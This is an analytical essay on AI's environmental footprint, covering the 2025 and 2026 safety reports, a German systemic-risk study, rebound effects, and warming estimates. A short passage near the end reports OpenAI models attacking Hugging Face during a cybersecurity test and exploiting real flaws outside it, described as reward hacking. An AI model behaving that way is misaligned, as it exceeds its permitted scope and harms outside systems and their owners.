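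The section also covers water use and hardware manufacturing. Water evaporates when it cools data centres and power stations, and chip factories also consume water. Making and disposing of the hardware can account for up to half of a model's total emissions, depending on where and how the model runs.

Several of the remedies make another problem worse. Dry cooling saves water at power stations but makes them less efficient. Nuclear plants emit almost no carbon but need more cooling water than gas plants. More efficient chips use less electricity, but replacing the old ones takes more manufacturing. Operators can pause some computing when demand on the grid is high, which cuts emissions by nearly 30% in some regions, but they can't do that while a user is waiting for an answer.

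The International AI Safety Report acknowledged that nobody had a precise total for the energy, emissions or materials that general-purpose AI used, because companies did not report it separately from the other work in their data centres. Companies also did not have to disclose how much energy went on training and how much on use, or whether customers were using the models to help or harm the environment. Chip-makers released little data on manufacturing emissions, partly to protect their trade secrets. The amount of computation needed for a given capability was also unclear, which makes it hard for a regulator to set an energy target for a model or a task.

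Forecasts were just as uncertain, with estimates of US data centres' electricity use in 2030 ranging from 270 to 930 terawatt-hours. The writers also cautioned against simply extending past trends. Global internet traffic grew more than tenfold between 2010 and 2020, yet data centres' electricity use rose by only 6%, because equipment became much more efficient.

### What changed in 2026

The 2026 report has no separate section on the environment. It keeps a section on only one of the six systemic risks covered in 2025, labour markets, and adds one on human autonomy. It also drops the section on bias, which the 2025 report placed under malfunctions. A footnote acknowledges that the 2025 report "also addressed issues such as bias, environmental impacts, privacy, and copyright", but does not mention the dropped sections on the global research divide and market concentration.

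Some of the old material now appears elsewhere. The chapter on risk management lists ten challenges for policymakers, including the danger that many services fail together because they depend on the same model. The labour section mentions that rich countries will probably benefit from AI sooner than poor ones. A review of AI companies' safety frameworks mentions discrimination, which a minority of the frameworks cover.

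The 2025 report treated the rising demand for power as a source of environmental harm. The 2026 report's chapter on future capabilities instead considers whether a shortage of electricity will slow AI progress. It projects that the largest training runs of 2030 will need 4–16 gigawatts, and concludes that power supply will probably not prevent further growth before then.

The two remaining sections on systemic risks cover jobs and human autonomy. National studies from Denmark and the United States found no effect of AI on overall employment, though other research found falling employment among early-career workers in the most exposed occupations. The autonomy section examines whether people who rely on AI can still form their own judgements and act on them. In one study, clinicians became about 6% worse at detecting tumours without AI after several months of working with it. In an experiment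 with 2,784 participants, people were less likely to correct an AI system's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort. The report says that research on AI and critical thinking is only beginning, so stronger evidence does not explain why the new section replaced the old ones.

### The reason for the narrower scope

In the foreword to the 2026 report, Bengio writes that after "extensive consultation" the team narrowed the scope to "emerging risks", meaning "risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities". He reasons that careful analysis should be especially useful there because uncertainty is high. The narrower scope is also meant to complement other work, including that of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. A note on the report's scope adds that the declaration issued after the Bletchley Park summit had emphasised safety risks at the frontier.

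This is a reasonable way to divide the work, but it does not clearly exclude the environment. Shortly before the 2025 report came out, OpenAI announced unexpectedly strong results from its o3 model, and Bengio added a note describing them as relevant to energy use, as well as to jobs and loss of control. Part of o3's improvement came from using more computation on each problem, so this advance at the frontier directly increased the demand for computing. The method had spread widely among developers by the time of the 2026 report.

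Uncertainty doesn't exclude the environment either, given the gaps that the 2025 report identified. It is also not obvious who should take over the subject. The 2026 report leaves the broader concerns of human rights, fairness, accountability and privacy to other assessments. It mentions environmental impacts only in the attached footnote, so it is unclear whether the UN panel is expected to cover them.

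A better defence of the change is that energy specialists already follow the subject. The 2025 section took many of its figures from the International Energy Agency, and a team of mostly AI researchers has more to add on deceptive models than on power stations. But an energy agency has no reason to compare data centres' emissions with cyberattacks or job losses, whereas the 2025 report at least covered them together.

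### What the omission implies

Leaving the environment out was a decision about scope. The International AI Safety Report 2026 describes its chapter on risks as "not an exhaustive survey" and adds that including a risk does not necessarily mean it is likely, severe or in need of a policy response. The omission therefore does not indicate how large the environmental risk is.

The executive summary states that the risks of general-purpose AI "fall into three categories" and names only two systemic risks, so an official who used it as a checklist would miss the environment, discrimination and copyright.

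The EU code of practice's drafters had applied a similar test when they removed discrimination from their core list. Such tests favour dangers that grow with a model's abilities over harms that depend mainly on how many people use AI or which energy sources power it. The choice matters more in the EU's code because companies act on its core list, while governments that read the safety report can also consult other assessments.

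The change gives the distraction argument some support, but not much. The 2025 report listed bias and privacy violations among the already well-established harms, and neither has its own section in the 2026 report. But the 2025 list also included scams, sexual images made without consent and unreliable answers, which the 2026 report still covers. The section on loss of control shrank from about ten pages to eight, but the whole chapter on risks shrank by almost half, so the section's share of the chapter rose from 10% to about 15%.

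The clearest loss from dropping the section on the environment is continuity between editions. Each risk section in the 2026 report describes what has changed since the previous edition and what evidence is still missing. The environment no longer has a section to record whether companies have begun to publish the figures that were missing in 2025.

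## A German assessment of systemic environmental risks

In December 2025, the Gesellschaft für Informatik, Germany's professional association for computer science, published *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025). The study looks beyond AI's use of electricity and water to the ways AI could harm the environment by changing industries, habits and infrastructure. The second International AI Safety Report, published two months after the study, has no section on the environment. The study is part of a project on the systemic and existential risks of AI, which Germany's federal research ministry funds and the technology-assessment institute ITAS runs.

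ITAS's call for bids, *Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, offered up to €70,000 and gave rebound effects and path dependence as examples of what the institute had in mind. Both feature heavily in the finished study, but because the call had already named them, their prominence is weak evidence that they matter more than other mechanisms.

Schön and colleagues found no established definition of systemic environmental risk, so they wrote their own. It covers large-scale harms to climate, biodiversity, fresh water and other Earth-system processes. These harms cut across economic sectors and arise less from AI's direct footprint than from "emergent, system-level interactions". They spread through feedback loops, under competitive market pressure and weak governance, and may be out of proportion to their causes, hard to attribute, irreversible and unfairly distributed.

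This definition is much closer to the meaning of systemic risk in banking than the EU AI Act's is. But it includes market pressure and weak governance, which are among the causes the study set out to find, so it is unsurprising that they lie behind the risks.

### The direct footprint and what it leaves out

The direct footprint is the best-measured part of AI's environmental impact. *Environmental Cost of AI's Energy Use* (Aczel, Chamanara and colleagues, 2026) estimates the carbon, water and land footprints of the electricity that data centres use. According to UNU-INWEH, the United Nations University institute that published the report in June 2026, data centres used 448 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2025, which would rank them 11th among countries by electricity use. Their demand could reach 945 TWh by 2030, and generating that much electricity would emit the equivalent of 399 million tonnes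 of carbon dioxide, about 1% of the world's energy-related emissions today.

According to UN India's *AI's environmental costs threaten water, land and climate*, the water footprint of all data centres could equal the basic domestic water needs of 1.3 billion people, and their land footprint could exceed 14,500 square kilometres, roughly twice the Jakarta metropolitan area. AI's own share is smaller, because these totals include data centres that stream films and run online banks.

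The International Energy Agency (IEA), in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, expects almost the same demand in 2030, 950 TWh or about 3% of the world's electricity. But its figure for 2025 is 485 TWh, so the two official bodies differ by 8% on how much electricity data centres have already used. Kitson (2026), in *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*, reports that the agency's newest outlook, from November 2026, puts demand in 2030 at about 1,000 TWh and projects a 70% rise in data centres' carbon emissions. Emissions would rise less than electricity use, which would roughly double, so the agency seems to expect somewhat cleaner power.

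Aczel and colleagues stress that low-carbon electricity does not necessarily use little water or land. A data centre's environmental impact also depends heavily on its location. Schön and colleagues cite figures from 2020 showing that carbon-free sources supplied 94% of the energy for Google's data centre in Finland but only 4% for the one in Singapore. Good data centres in cool climates use less than a litre of water per kilowatt-hour, while those in hot, dry places can use as much as nine litres.

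The choice of what to count can matter even more. Google reported that a typical text prompt to Gemini used 0.26 millilitres of water, and the French developer Mistral reported 45 millilitres for an answer of about a page. Mistral's figure is more than 170 times as high, but Google counted only the water that cools its data centres, whereas Mistral also included indirect uses. The UN totals are based on electricity use, so they leave out the effects of mining metals, making chips and disposing of old servers.

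Two identical data centres on the same grid would have equal direct footprints even if one ran software that helps a utility use more wind power and the other ran software that helps an oil company find new fields. An assessment of direct footprints alone would rate them the same.

This also complicates a common reply to figures like the UN's. One expert told the Australian Science Media Centre, in *AI to chew through land, water and power by 2030, UN warns*, that "AI is not the largest environmental threat we face" and that fossil fuels, land degradation and industrial agriculture pose far greater risks. That is right as a comparison of footprints, but companies also use AI in those industries. The world's energy-related carbon emissions are about 38 billion tonnes a year. If AI raised or lowered them by 1%, the change of 380 million tonnes would nearly equal the projected footprint of all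 data centres in 2030.

### Three levels of cause and effect

Schön and colleagues arrange these indirect effects on three levels: structural conditions, amplification mechanisms and the resulting impacts.

Structural conditions are the economic, political and technical circumstances in which companies develop AI. Schön and colleagues name concentrated power, weak governance, market pressure and opacity, and argue that each reinforces the next. A few rich companies lobby against environmental rules. Without such rules, firms gain a competitive advantage by leaving others to bear the environmental harm. Competition then gives them a reason to keep their data secret, and secrecy keeps customers and regulators dependent on them. Their example is the negotiations over the EU AI Act, in which the European Parliament's stronger environmental provisions were lost. They see corporate influence in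 this loss, though the outcome alone does not show who caused it.

In the study, seven amplification mechanisms turn those conditions into damage. Two are rebound effects and path dependence. The others are the integration of AI into infrastructure, where one failure can set off others; the habit of putting profit first when goals conflict; biased data; climate misinformation; and "digital solutionism", the belief that technology can solve environmental problems without changes in consumption or politics.

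The most concrete examples come from waste sorting. Buyers can have a sorting robot tuned for speed or purity, and a plant that chooses speed may produce lower-quality recycled material. One researcher found that a model trained at one American plant failed at another nearby.

The impacts include physical damage such as pollution and lost habitats, the loss of local knowledge, and failures that spread from one sector to another. A food-security expert worried that farmers who follow AI advice might forget traditional techniques and abandon local crops. A region that relies on fewer crops and skills copes less well when a harvest fails or the software stops working.

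### Rebound effects

Schön and colleagues consider rebound one of the best-supported mechanisms, and divide it into three kinds. A direct rebound occurs when people use more of something because it has become cheaper. An indirect rebound occurs when they use the money or time saved for something else that pollutes, such as a flight. An economy-wide rebound occurs when higher productivity makes the whole economy grow and use more resources.

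Self-driving cars show how much depends on people's response. Pérez-Ortiz (2026), in *Position*, cites research in which automation cut a car's operating emissions by 21% on average, through better fuel economy. Easier travel also encourages longer commutes, draws passengers away from public transport and adds trips by empty cars. Estimates of the extra distance that households would travel range from 2% to 47%. If the 21% saving applies to every mile, the result is easy to work out:

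| Extra distance | Emissions relative to before | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.79 × 1.02 = 0.81 | 19% lower |
| 27% | 0.79 × 1.27 = 1.00 | None |
| 47% | 0.79 × 1.47 = 1.16 | 16% higher |

The saving and the extra distance come from separate studies, so the table illustrates the mechanism but is not a forecast. One of them also counted manufacturing, extra use and new infrastructure, and found that self-driving electric cars might emit about 8% more over their lifetimes than ordinary electric cars.

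AI itself seems to follow the same pattern. The trade publication Enlit World reports that the energy needed for each AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. Yet data centres' electricity demand rose by 17% in 2025, compared with 3% for total demand worldwide, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*.

Only the part of that growth that came from AI becoming cheaper is a rebound. Some would have happened anyway, because of better models or the more than $400 billion that five large technology companies invested that year. Schön and colleagues cite more direct evidence from Meta, whose researchers reported that efficiency gains had encouraged new uses of AI and that total electricity demand kept rising.

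### Path dependence

Path dependence means an earlier choice makes later alternatives harder or more expensive. In the extreme case, known as lock-in, the alternatives are no longer available.

A recycling plant that buys sorting robots pays a recurring fee for updated models, while the supplier typically keeps the data the robots collect. The plant may also have laid off its human sorters. If the robots perform poorly, the managers have to recruit new workers, buy a different system without the old data, or admit that the investment was a mistake. One expert thought plants might keep robots longer than their performance warranted, simply to justify the cost.

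Habits of thought can have a similar effect. Once universities teach methods that need enormous computing power, and chip-makers and research funders plan around them, methods that need less computing have trouble being taken seriously. Schön and colleagues add that regulation can narrow in the same way. If the rules cover only the direct footprint, companies have no reason to consider other effects.

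Path dependence fits the "potentially irreversible" part of the definition better than rebound effects do. A rebound can shrink again when prices rise, but the effects of a pipeline, a power contract or a lost skill last much longer.

### The oil and gas case

For this case, Schön and colleagues interviewed a petroleum engineer and a researcher on climate technology policy. Their answers run through all three levels.

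The structural conditions favour extraction. Technology companies earn money from oil and gas contracts, and the policy researcher said companies promising to become climate neutral leave these services out of their accounts. Kunkel and colleagues cite a study that found the digital sector invested about four times as much in oil and gas in 2022 as in renewable and nuclear energy. Outsiders can't easily check what the software does. In India, for example, a central agency holds the geological data, and the engineer said academics struggle to access it.

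Several mechanisms then raise production. India's state-owned Oil and Natural Gas Corporation used AI to choose three drilling sites, and all three wells were productive. Successful exploration lowers costs, and cheaper oil creates a rebound effect by encouraging people to burn more of it. Successful exploration also creates path dependence by keeping oil companies competitive for longer. The policy researcher compared AI with fracking, which opened up reserves that companies could not previously reach. Developers have also begun asking for direct gas connections to new data centres, so the AI industry is becoming a customer of the fossil fuel industry.

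The engineer expected companies to drill wherever they found oil, regardless of environmental damage or the people living there. The policy researcher expected more logging and some leaks as drilling moved into new areas. Both thought AI would slow the move away from fossil fuels.

The case makes the mechanism easy to understand but does not show how large its effect is. Three productive wells out of three means little without the usual success rate in that area or a count of the sites where AI was wrong. New oil also partly replaces oil that others would have produced. If a new field produces a million barrels and lower prices lead other producers to pump 600,000 fewer, the world burns only 400,000 more. Schön and colleagues did not estimate this net increase, so nobody can compare the case with the UN's footprint figures.

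### How far the evidence goes

Schön and colleagues explain that they wrote a narrative review, choosing sources for their relevance rather than by a fixed, repeatable procedure. They also disclose that Schön alone made the selection, which leaned towards work in English and included reports that had not been peer reviewed.

Six people, two for each case study (farming and biodiversity, oil and gas, and waste), gave interviews of 30 to 60 minutes. The questions followed the framework, and Schön then sorted the answers into the framework's categories. Schön and colleagues say they wanted the interviews only to illustrate the framework. Interviews run this way can do that, but they are unlikely to prove it wrong.

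Schön and colleagues conclude that AI is on course to "accelerate rather than mitigate environmental harm" unless someone intervenes. Their evidence is not enough to support this, because they deliberately concentrated on the harm and did not weigh it against the benefits. The study is more useful as a list of mechanisms to look for than as an overall judgement of AI.

### AI that cuts emissions

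Some of the benefits are easy to check. Software can coordinate the turbines in a wind farm so that they produce more electricity from the same wind, and the operator can measure the result. Both experts in the oil and gas case acknowledged that AI helps companies find leaks of methane, a potent greenhouse gas.

*AI for a Planet Under Pressure* (Galaz, Schewenius and colleagues, 2025) drew on more than 8,500 academic publications and concluded that AI could greatly speed up sustainability research. Google DeepMind helped fund the report and employs two of its contributors. Even so, Galaz and colleagues describe AI's long-term effect on emissions as contested, and note that the more hopeful analyses depend on targeted investment and supportive climate policy.

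Kunkel and colleagues cite a finding that AI could help with 93% of 25 environmental targets in the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. This count doesn't measure how large the improvements would be. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, report that more than 80% of studies portray AI's environmental effect as positive, but most of them examine particular applications and neglect the wider effects.

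The potential emissions savings from AI are also not automatic. Eco-Business' *AI's energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions* describes IEA findings that AI's demand for power is growing faster than its use to cut emissions. Policies to promote AI in the energy sector cover less than half of the world's energy demand, and open-data policies cover only 10% of global electricity consumption.

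Even with better electricity metering and a good estimate of the footprint, AI's net effect on emissions remains uncertain, because avoided emissions and rebounds both depend on what would have happened without AI. For example, if AI avoided between 300 and 700 million tonnes of emissions a year, data centres emitted 400 million, and rebounds added between zero and 300 million, the result could be anywhere from a saving of 300 million tonnes to an increase of 400 million.

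### What planetary boundaries add

The planetary-boundaries framework estimates safe limits for nine Earth-system processes, including climate change, biodiversity loss, freshwater use and nutrient pollution. O'Neill and colleagues report that humanity has crossed seven of the nine. Crossing a boundary raises the risk of serious damage but is not an existential catastrophe. Whether climate change could become one is a separate dispute.

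One advantage of the framework is that it treats different kinds of damage separately, so a fall in carbon emissions can't obscure a rise in water or land use. The limits are also absolute, so greater efficiency doesn't count as success if total use still grows.

O'Neill and colleagues use an extended version called the Doughnut, developed by the economist Kate Raworth, which adds a minimum level of social needs, such as health and education, below the environmental limits. In their hypothetical scenario, AI reduces nutrient pollution and land conversion but worsens climate change and increases water use. Health and education improve, while employment and equality suffer. They use the scenario to lay out these trade-offs, not as a forecast.

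The planetary boundaries apply to humanity as a whole, so somebody would have to decide how much of the remaining room AI should get. Whether every industry should shrink equally, or AI should get more room if it helps other industries pollute less, is a political choice. Schön and colleagues recommend bringing AI into line with the boundaries but do not propose a share. Global totals can also hide local harm, since a data centre that uses up the water in a dry valley hardly changes the world's use of fresh water.

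### Well-aligned systems that do damage

In the 2026 position paper that supplied the figures on self-driving cars, Pérez-Ortiz uses planetary limits to argue for "planet-centred" AI. According to Pérez-Ortiz, AI safety researchers mostly study whether a system pursues its intended goals and stays under control. Pérez-Ortiz calls that work essential but thinks a system could meet both conditions and still worsen an ecological crisis, because the intended goal may do harm once enough people pursue it.

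Drones that help farmers use less pesticide are one example. They succeed by their designers' chosen measure, the amount of chemicals on a field. But small farmers mostly can't get the technology, so it favours large single-crop farms, which depend on heavy pesticide use in the first place. Pérez-Ortiz gives no figure for how much land has changed hands as a result, so the example shows how drones that work as intended could plausibly cause harm, but not how much.

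Pérez-Ortiz would set stricter requirements for some projects than for others. Adjusting wind turbines is a well-defined problem, so ordinary methods are enough. When people disagree about the goal or don't understand the system, developers should first map who and what the technology will affect, and explain how its outputs are supposed to make a difference. They should also compare it with doing the same job without AI, test for rebound effects, and plan how to withdraw it if it does harm.

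A critic might reply that environmental damage eventually hurts people, so existing human-centred approaches could cover it if developers applied them properly. Pérez-Ortiz answers that developers using these approaches notice the damage too late, after it has begun to harm someone. That is a reason to monitor ecosystems directly, but it is less clear that it calls for a new paradigm.

The paper also claims that, where problems are complex and contested, AI optimised for narrow goals is more likely to worsen instability than to reduce it. Pérez-Ortiz describes this claim as falsifiable. The proposed test is whether planet-centred systems do better than conventional ones, for instance by causing smaller rebounds. But this tests a different claim, because planet-centred systems could do better even if conventional ones also did more good than harm.

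Pérez-Ortiz relies on the German assessment for several points about systemic risk, and both works draw on a 2021 article by Galaz and others. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two independent studies.

### AI in an economy built on growth

In a February 2026 paper, O'Neill and colleagues extend the argument from single applications to the whole economy. AI researchers use "alignment" to mean getting a system to act in line with human intentions and values. O'Neill and colleagues doubt that companies can build AI that serves human wellbeing and the environment in an economy that pursues endless growth. They belong to the post-growth school, which wants wealthy countries to stop treating growth in gross domestic product (GDP) as a goal.

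According to the German assessment, the growth economy makes both environmental and existential risks worse. Companies that compete for profit have reasons to put speed ahead of safety. If AI made the economy grow explosively, energy and material use would probably rise with it and outweigh any gains in efficiency. A superintelligent system that had learned to pursue growth might treat people as resources for its own expansion.

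The argument about competition is the most convincing, because the incentives already exist. The environmental danger depends on how much growth AI brings, and O'Neill and colleagues collect forecasts that range from a marginal effect to explosive growth.

The link to superintelligence is the weakest. Developers train models on text and tasks, and nobody gives a model the goal of raising GDP, so O'Neill and colleagues would have to explain how a model would come to pursue growth. Even countries that had given up on growth might race to build AI for military reasons. The paper contains no economic model or historical comparison that could separate the effect of growth from that of military rivalry, although it suggests models researchers could use.

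Their remedies include not-for-profit AI laboratories, caps on the resources that AI may use, and a preference for specialised tools over autonomous agents. They also propose "satisficing", which means meeting several basic needs without pushing any one goal to the extreme.

### The problem of attribution

A broader framework makes it harder to say what AI caused. When AI helps an oil company find a field, at least five parties contribute to the resulting emissions: the developer that writes the model, the cloud company that runs it, the oil company that drills, the government that issues the licence and the drivers who burn the fuel. The total would be five times too high if each of them counted all the emissions, and zero if each blamed the others. Schön and colleagues acknowledge this "attribution problem" and say it gives companies plausible deniability.

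Rebound effects and path dependence are both much older than AI, which is a problem for Schön and colleagues' argument. In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons described how more efficient steam engines increased the demand for coal. Railways and container ships created path dependence. Schön and colleagues reply that AI spreads faster, reaches more industries, is harder to inspect and often depends on a few shared models. These are good reasons to expect larger effects, but the study does not measure AI's contribution separately from that of ordinary software.

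The framework is also so broad that it is hard to refute. Rising emissions would fit the claim that AI accelerates the damage, but falling emissions wouldn't count against it, because a rebound could still follow. Schön and colleagues treat the uncertainty as a reason for precaution, which is reasonable where harm might be irreversible. But a government can't use precaution alone to decide whether to worry first about oil exploration, targeted advertising or sorting robots. To decide that, someone has to pick one application, set a boundary for the analysis and compare the application with a realistic alternative, as the research on self-driving cars did.

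The difficulty affects policy too. Schön and colleagues want companies to assess systemic risks before releasing a model. But the developer of a general-purpose model can't know who will use it to look for oil, whereas a cloud company that signs a contract with an oil producer can know. Kunkel and colleagues propose that technology companies report the emissions that result from the use of their products. This would place the duty closer to the companies that have the information, but no company could see a rebound that spreads through the whole economy.

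A resource cap avoids much of this problem. If a government limited data centres to 100 TWh a year, doubling their efficiency would allow twice as much computing, but electricity use could not exceed the limit. Nobody would need to work out whose efficiency gain had caused which demand. The cap would have to apply widely, though, because companies could move their data centres abroad. It also would not affect the oil field unless a separate limit covered fossil fuels.

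## The argument that the AI race is an existential threat through the climate

Schön and colleagues describe how AI could do large and possibly irreversible damage to the environment. Six philosophers and computer scientists go further in *Good News and Bad News About AGI and Climate Change* (Hattiangadi, Dubhashi and colleagues, 2026) and link that damage to human survival. They were responding to the warnings of human extinction that followed a researcher's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026. They think machines are very unlikely to destroy humanity, but that the race to build them could help destroy it by heating the planet.

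Their argument is informal, but it comes down to four premises:

1. AI is very unlikely to cause human extinction, because nobody has good reason to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at almost any intellectual task, in the near future.
2. The race to build AGI is adding to emissions from fossil fuels.
3. Those emissions could hasten the point at which climate change becomes catastrophic and irreversible.
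4. Climate change of that kind is an existential risk.

The last three premises imply that the race contributes to an existential risk. That is a weak conclusion, since cement plants and cruise ships contribute in the same sense. The article's summary draws a stronger conclusion, that reckless expansion of data centres is "a bigger threat" than AGI. Supporting that also requires the first premise and some idea of how large the two risks are.

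### Whether AGI is close

Hattiangadi and colleagues direct their first premise against a 2026 paper by Alan Chan and others, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Chan's team observes that AI already does much of AI research and predicts that it will do all of it by 2028. Each generation of models would then build the next one faster, in an "intelligence explosion" that leads to superhuman AI.

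The critics reply that progress also depends on chip design, data, training environments and perhaps new discoveries in cognitive science. A shortage of any one of these could hold up the rest. If programming takes half the time in a research project and waiting for experiments takes the other half, even instant programming would only double the pace.

The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Anthropic estimated in September that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Decrypt reported in October that Google DeepMind had found no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, and that people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. This pattern is consistent with a bottleneck. But in late November DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told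 The News International that AI's help in building its successors had been a major factor in recent gains. Full automation by 2028 remains a forecast, but the critics go too far in saying there is "no evidence" that it is even remotely likely.

They also argue that nobody has a roadmap to AGI, which makes its imminent arrival "highly uncertain", and conclude that any rational estimate of the risk must be tiny. This doesn't follow, just as a doctor who can't tell whether a lump is cancerous does not put the chance of cancer at almost zero. It also doesn't help much to ask why machines should discover how to build something more intelligent than people if people can't, since the programmers who wrote the best chess programs could not play chess as well as their programs do.

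The article disputes that AGI will arrive by about 2030, but its climate argument runs to 2100. If AGI arrived in 2045, the critics would have been right that the companies' forecasts were too early, but AGI could still be dangerous.

Their last reason concerns an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. Hattiangadi and colleagues object to saying that the models had "gone rogue". They call the behaviour reward hacking, which means completing a task in a way the designers did not intend. They hold OpenAI fully responsible because it had trained the models to be persistent, removed many safeguards and left the models running for weeks with too little supervision.

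This usefully corrects talk of rebellious machines, but it offers less reassurance. Whether or not the models had intentions, they exploited real flaws in software outside the test environment, and more capable models with the same persistence could do more damage. The International AI Safety Report's definition of loss of control also does not require an AI system to have intentions.

### The 3 percent figure

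The article puts AI's energy demand at 3% of global consumption by 2030 and links to the UN University's report on data centres. But the report's figure is for electricity, not all energy, and covers every kind of data centre. Aczel and colleagues project that AI will account for about 40% of data centres' electricity use in 2030, up from 20% in 2025.

Electricity is only part of the energy people use, because most cars, boilers and furnaces still burn fuel directly. The IEA equates 13 exajoules with 3% of global final energy consumption, the energy that reaches users, so the total is about 433 exajoules. One terawatt-hour is 0.0036 exajoules, which allows a rough conversion:

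| Projected use in 2030 | Electricity | Share of world electricity | Share of all final energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All data centres | 945 TWh | Almost 3% | About 0.8% |
| AI alone | 378 TWh | About 1.2% | About 0.3% |

Read literally, then, the article's figure for AI is about ten times too high.

The claim about fossil fuels is better supported, at least for the United States in the next few years. Rhodium Group's *The Impacts of Rising Electricity Demand from Data Centers on US Energy* (2026) models a scenario in which data centres grow faster than in its baseline. Utilities can't add much new capacity by 2030, so existing gas and coal plants would meet 55–85% of the extra demand. By 2035 there is time to build more solar and wind, if market conditions favour them. In Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of AI data centres, utilities almost doubled their coal generation, according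 to Spotlight PA (2026).

Global projections seem more encouraging, but they don't show that data centres add no emissions. The IEA expects renewables and nuclear power to cover all the growth in electricity demand through 2030, according to Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030*. *Powering Data* (Kim, Behar and colleagues, 2026) cites a projection that renewables will supply more than half of data centres' power by then. But if a country builds just enough wind farms to cover its new data centres, its coal plants keep running as before. Without the data centres, the same wind farms could have replaced some of the coal.

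Emissions totals depend heavily on the comparison used. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Data Center Power Play* (2026) estimates that, without stronger clean-energy policies, the fossil generation added to power data centres would raise US emissions by 229–342 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year by 2035. The IEA puts emissions from all the world's data centres at about 350 million tonnes in that year, only slightly above the upper US estimate.

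It is also unclear how much of this demand comes from the race to AGI. Aczel and colleagues estimate that running models for users takes 80–90% of AI's energy. If every laboratory gave up on AGI but people kept using chatbots, most of the demand would remain. Companies might build fewer data centres, though, if investors stopped expecting AGI.

### How much warming AI would cause

The total warming from carbon dioxide is roughly proportional to the total amount emitted. In its 2021 assessment, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, estimated that every 1,000 billion tonnes warms the planet by about 0.45°C, with a likely range of 0.27–0.63°C. A decade of emissions therefore causes warming of about:

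yearly emissions × 10 × 0.45°C per 1,000 billion tonnes

Aczel and colleagues project that all data centres will emit 399 million tonnes in 2030, and AI's 40% share of that is about 160 million tonnes. The IEA (2025) gave 500 million tonnes as a high figure for 2035. Nearly half of the world's data centres are in the United States, so doubling the Union of Concerned Scientists' upper US estimate gives a rough worldwide figure of 700 million tonnes.

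| Assumption | Yearly emissions | Ten-year total | Warming |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone, 2030 level | 160 million tonnes | 1.6 billion tonnes | 0.0007°C |
| All data centres, 2030 level | 400 million tonnes | 4 billion tonnes | 0.0018°C |
| All data centres, IEA's high figure | 500 million tonnes | 5 billion tonnes | 0.0023°C |
| US upper estimate, doubled | 700 million tonnes | 7 billion tonnes | 0.0032°C |

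Using the top of the IPCC's range would raise each result by 40%. The calculations leave out chip manufacturing and treat all greenhouse gases as carbon dioxide, but neither simplification changes the order of magnitude.

A cruder method gives a similar answer. Eco-Business' *Countries' climate plans point to 2.6°C* reports a UN Environment Programme (UNEP) finding that five years of emissions at current levels add around 0.1°C to peak warming. The world emitted 58.4 billion tonnes of greenhouse gases in 2025, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026), so five years at that rate would total 292 billion tonnes. On that basis, 4 billion tonnes would add about 0.0014°C.

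Health Policy Watch's *World has missed 1.5C warming target, UN declares* puts the current rate of warming at around a quarter of a degree per decade, or 0.025°C a year. At that rate, an extra 0.0018°C would hasten the arrival of any given temperature by about 26 days.

For comparison, UNEP expects current policies to lead to 2.8°C of warming by 2100 (Desdemona Despair, *UN Emissions Gap Report*, 2026), while the IEA's latest outlook is that the world is on course for at least 2.4°C (Evans, *IEA*, 2026). The difference between these two figures is more than 200 times the warming from a decade of data centres.

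Small contributions still matter to climate policy, because almost every industry could use its small share as an excuse not to cut emissions. For an even chance of limiting warming to 1.5°C, the world can emit only about 130 billion more tonnes of carbon dioxide, according to Balkan Green Energy News' *UNEP 1.5°C warming threshold to be exceeded within the next few years*. Ten years of data centre emissions at the 2030 level would use up 3% of that.

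Hattiangadi and colleagues overstate the consequences of missing UNEP's targets, though. They write that the world must cut emissions by 18% this decade to have "a slim chance of avoiding climate catastrophe". In UNEP's report, that cut is part of a pathway in which warming peaks at 1.7–1.8°C and has around a 50% chance of returning to 1.5°C by 2100. Missing the target would make the damage worse, but UNEP does not treat it as the threshold for catastrophe.

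### What tipping points and indirect effects would have to add

A tipping point is a threshold beyond which part of the climate system keeps changing by itself, even if temperatures stop rising. For example, an ice sheet might keep melting because its surface has sunk to a lower, warmer altitude. UNEP warns that every fraction of a degree above 1.5°C raises the risk of irreversible changes to ice sheets, permafrost carbon, ocean circulation and corals.

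A tiny amount of extra warming could in principle have a very large effect by pushing a system past a tipping point. Suppose an ice sheet has one threshold, equally likely to lie anywhere between 1.5°C and 3.5°C, and warming peaks somewhere in that range. The chance that an extra 0.0018°C crosses the threshold is 0.0018 ÷ 2, or about 1 in 1,100. With ten such systems, the chance of crossing at least one threshold would be about 1 in 110. These odds are invented, but they show that even a small contribution to warming can add some risk.

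The argument also requires that crossing the threshold lead to an existential catastrophe, which is much harder to show. *Will AGI arrive before the worst climate tipping points*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the loss of an ice sheet may become inevitable long before the ice has melted. Rising seas could force people to abandon many of the world's great cities over centuries, but that would leave time to build others. Thawing permafrost would add to warming by releasing more greenhouse gas, but feedbacks would have to amplify the 0.0018°C of warming from data centres more than 500-fold to add a single degree.

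The IEA estimates that AI could indirectly raise world energy demand in 2035 by 1–4% by driving economic growth. If emissions rose in proportion, they would increase by roughly 400 million to 1.5 billion tonnes a year, and a decade at the top of that range would cause about 0.007°C of warming. But well-documented uses of AI could save more than 13 exajoules a year by 2035 if companies overcame the barriers to adopting them. None of these uses requires AGI, which also weakens the article's point that AGI would come too late to help with the climate.

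AI would have to cause about 22 billion tonnes of emissions a year to add even 0.1°C of warming in a decade. That is more than a third of current global emissions and about 55 times the projected footprint of data centres.

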